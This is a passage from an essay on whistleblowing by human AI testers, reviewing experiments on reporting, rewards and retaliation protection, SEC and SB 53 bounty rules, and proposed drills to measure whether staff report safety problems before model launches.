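| | Predicted for themselves (138 students) | Actually did it (149 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message without reporting | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused without reporting | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the experiment | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Only 14 students reported the experiment, and nine of them had first written the message. Testers who went along with a shortened test may likewise have had objections, even if a manager cites their cooperation to defend it.

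The students faced a stranger in a short experiment, with no salary at stake and no colleagues to disappoint. An AI tester has more to lose, but she also has expertise, a professional duty to find problems and more time to think. The 9.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how many AI staff would report. The gap between prediction and behaviour is more useful, because it suggests that surveys asking people whether they would speak up probably overstate how many would. In the poll of American workers, a third expected to stay silent, and the true share may well be higher.

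### Experiments with rewards and protection

For *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory game in which participants could report a law-breaking manager whose conduct benefited the firm and harmed the public. Financial rewards made them significantly more likely to report. Letting the public judge the whistleblowers encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm, but discouraged it when the public knew less.

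That second finding could matter a great deal for AI, because most people can see why an unsafe aircraft is a problem, but few can judge whether a model needed two more weeks of biological testing. A tester who reported a concern might reasonably expect strangers to see her as a troublemaker. But someone deciding whether to risk a career may act differently from a participant in a game for small sums.

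Offering money can also discourage reporting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel described workplace misconduct to more than 2,000 employees and varied the legal incentives for reporting it (*The Incentives Matrix*, 2010). When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive, particularly if it was small. The employees' answers were again predictions about an imaginary case. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards increase reporting but that the evidence on whether they weaken moral motives is mixed.

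Protection from dismissal has a drawback too. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider had participants play employers, employees and prosecutors. When protection was easy to get, some employees made false claims to keep their jobs, and reports became less useful to prosecutors. This supports the requirement in American laws that whistleblowers reasonably believe what they report, though the participants had no reputation to lose in a small profession.

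### Would bounties attract false reports?

When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the person who sent it between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. The other tips weren't necessarily false, because many true tips lead to a small fine or none, and cases take years. The SEC said that two people had sent more than 14,000 of the tips, so a reward programme needs enough staff to deal with persistent complainers.

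*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, examines whether larger rewards attract weaker cases. It found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra lawsuits had mostly been opportunistic, both shares should have fallen.

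Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed. If a regulator often punished innocent companies, obeying the law would no longer protect them, and they would have less reason to obey it. This argument is reassuring for fraud, where a regulator can take years to check a claim, but less so for a model launch. A false report that delays a release by a month has already harmed the company by the time an investigator rejects it, and a large number of weak tips could keep investigators from reaching a true one until after the launch.

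When the reward is a share of the fine, a whistleblower may earn more by waiting while the violation gets worse. Regulators can reduce the payment to someone who delays, as the SEC does. For AI, they could go further and pay only for warnings that arrive in time to prevent harm.

On balance, the evidence favours rewards where investigators can check a report and the law provides for large penalties. Some people may report out of conscience alone, but a tester with shares in her employer has a financial reason to keep quiet.

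### When there is no fine to share

A car engineer's case shows how a reward for reporting safety problems can work. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told American regulators that the company was failing to deal properly with engines that could seize up or catch fire. Hyundai dismissed him. In 2021, five years after his report, the US road safety agency paid him more than $24 million, which was the maximum 30% of the penalties Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had paid. He received that money only because the law requires carmakers to recall defective cars promptly and the penalties were large.

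An AI tester in California would do much worse under the same formula. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks is $1 million, so a 10% to 30% share would be $100,000 to $300,000. That is far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly risked. A single maximum fine would also not meet the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million. In any case, neither SB 53 nor Grassley's federal bill offers a bounty.

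If no rule was broken, the tester's share is zero, however useful her information is to the regulator.

The formula also pays her least when her warning works. If she persuades the company to finish the test before launch, there may be no violation to fine, whereas the fine could be enormous if the company ignores her and the model causes a disaster.

Beri and Baker suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of fines and making the fines high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. The European Union can already impose high fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could owe $300 million, and a 10% reward would be $30 million. But the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't require governments to pay rewards. Larger percentages also can't help where no rule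 exists, because there is no fine to share.

A better approach for release decisions would be to pay a fixed amount for any report that an independent panel judges accurate, important and timely, whether or not anyone broke the law. A fund could also replace lost salary and equity while a retaliation claim is pending. Both would need money from a levy on developers or from taxpayers, and the panel would have to avoid paying for every sincere disagreement. Compensating people for losses is probably the safer first step, because it removes a reason to keep quiet without giving them a reason to exaggerate.

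### How to test this at AI companies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use but of "unclear effectiveness", because results depend on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. The paper is about secret treaty breaches, but the same doubt applies to a small test team that shares a launch bonus.

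Companies could start by publishing how many safety reports they receive, how quickly they respond, what they change and how many of the people who reported still work there a year later. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. Neither the companies' figures nor the state's summary would show how many people saw a problem and didn't report it.

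An independent investigator could look for people who saw a warning sign and kept quiet by starting with problems that have already come to light, as Dyck and his colleagues did. For each serious incident, such as the Hugging Face breach, the investigator would use access logs and messages to list everyone who had seen a warning sign. The investigator would then ask each person in a confidential interview whether they had told anyone, whom they chose and what happened next. Studying 30 incidents this way would be more useful than studying another 30 famous whistleblowers, because the sample would include people who told no one.

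A randomised trial could test whether a particular channel or reward helps staff report problems. Companies already run similar drills, sending staff fake phishing emails to see who reports them. If staff agreed in advance to occasional drills, an outside evaluator could plant a harmless error in a practice test record, such as a required step that nobody had carried out. Some testers would have only the usual company hotline, while others could also contact an independent expert or earn a fixed reward. The evaluator would count how many testers reported the error before a mock release meeting, and how many reported an error in a record that had none.

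The trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% of testers reporting the error through the usual channel to 20% through the new one. Few companies have that many suitable testers, so several would have to take part. A drill also can't reproduce the fear of contradicting a chief executive who wants to launch. Researchers would still need the interviews about real incidents to find out whether people who report a planted error also speak up when their jobs are at risk.
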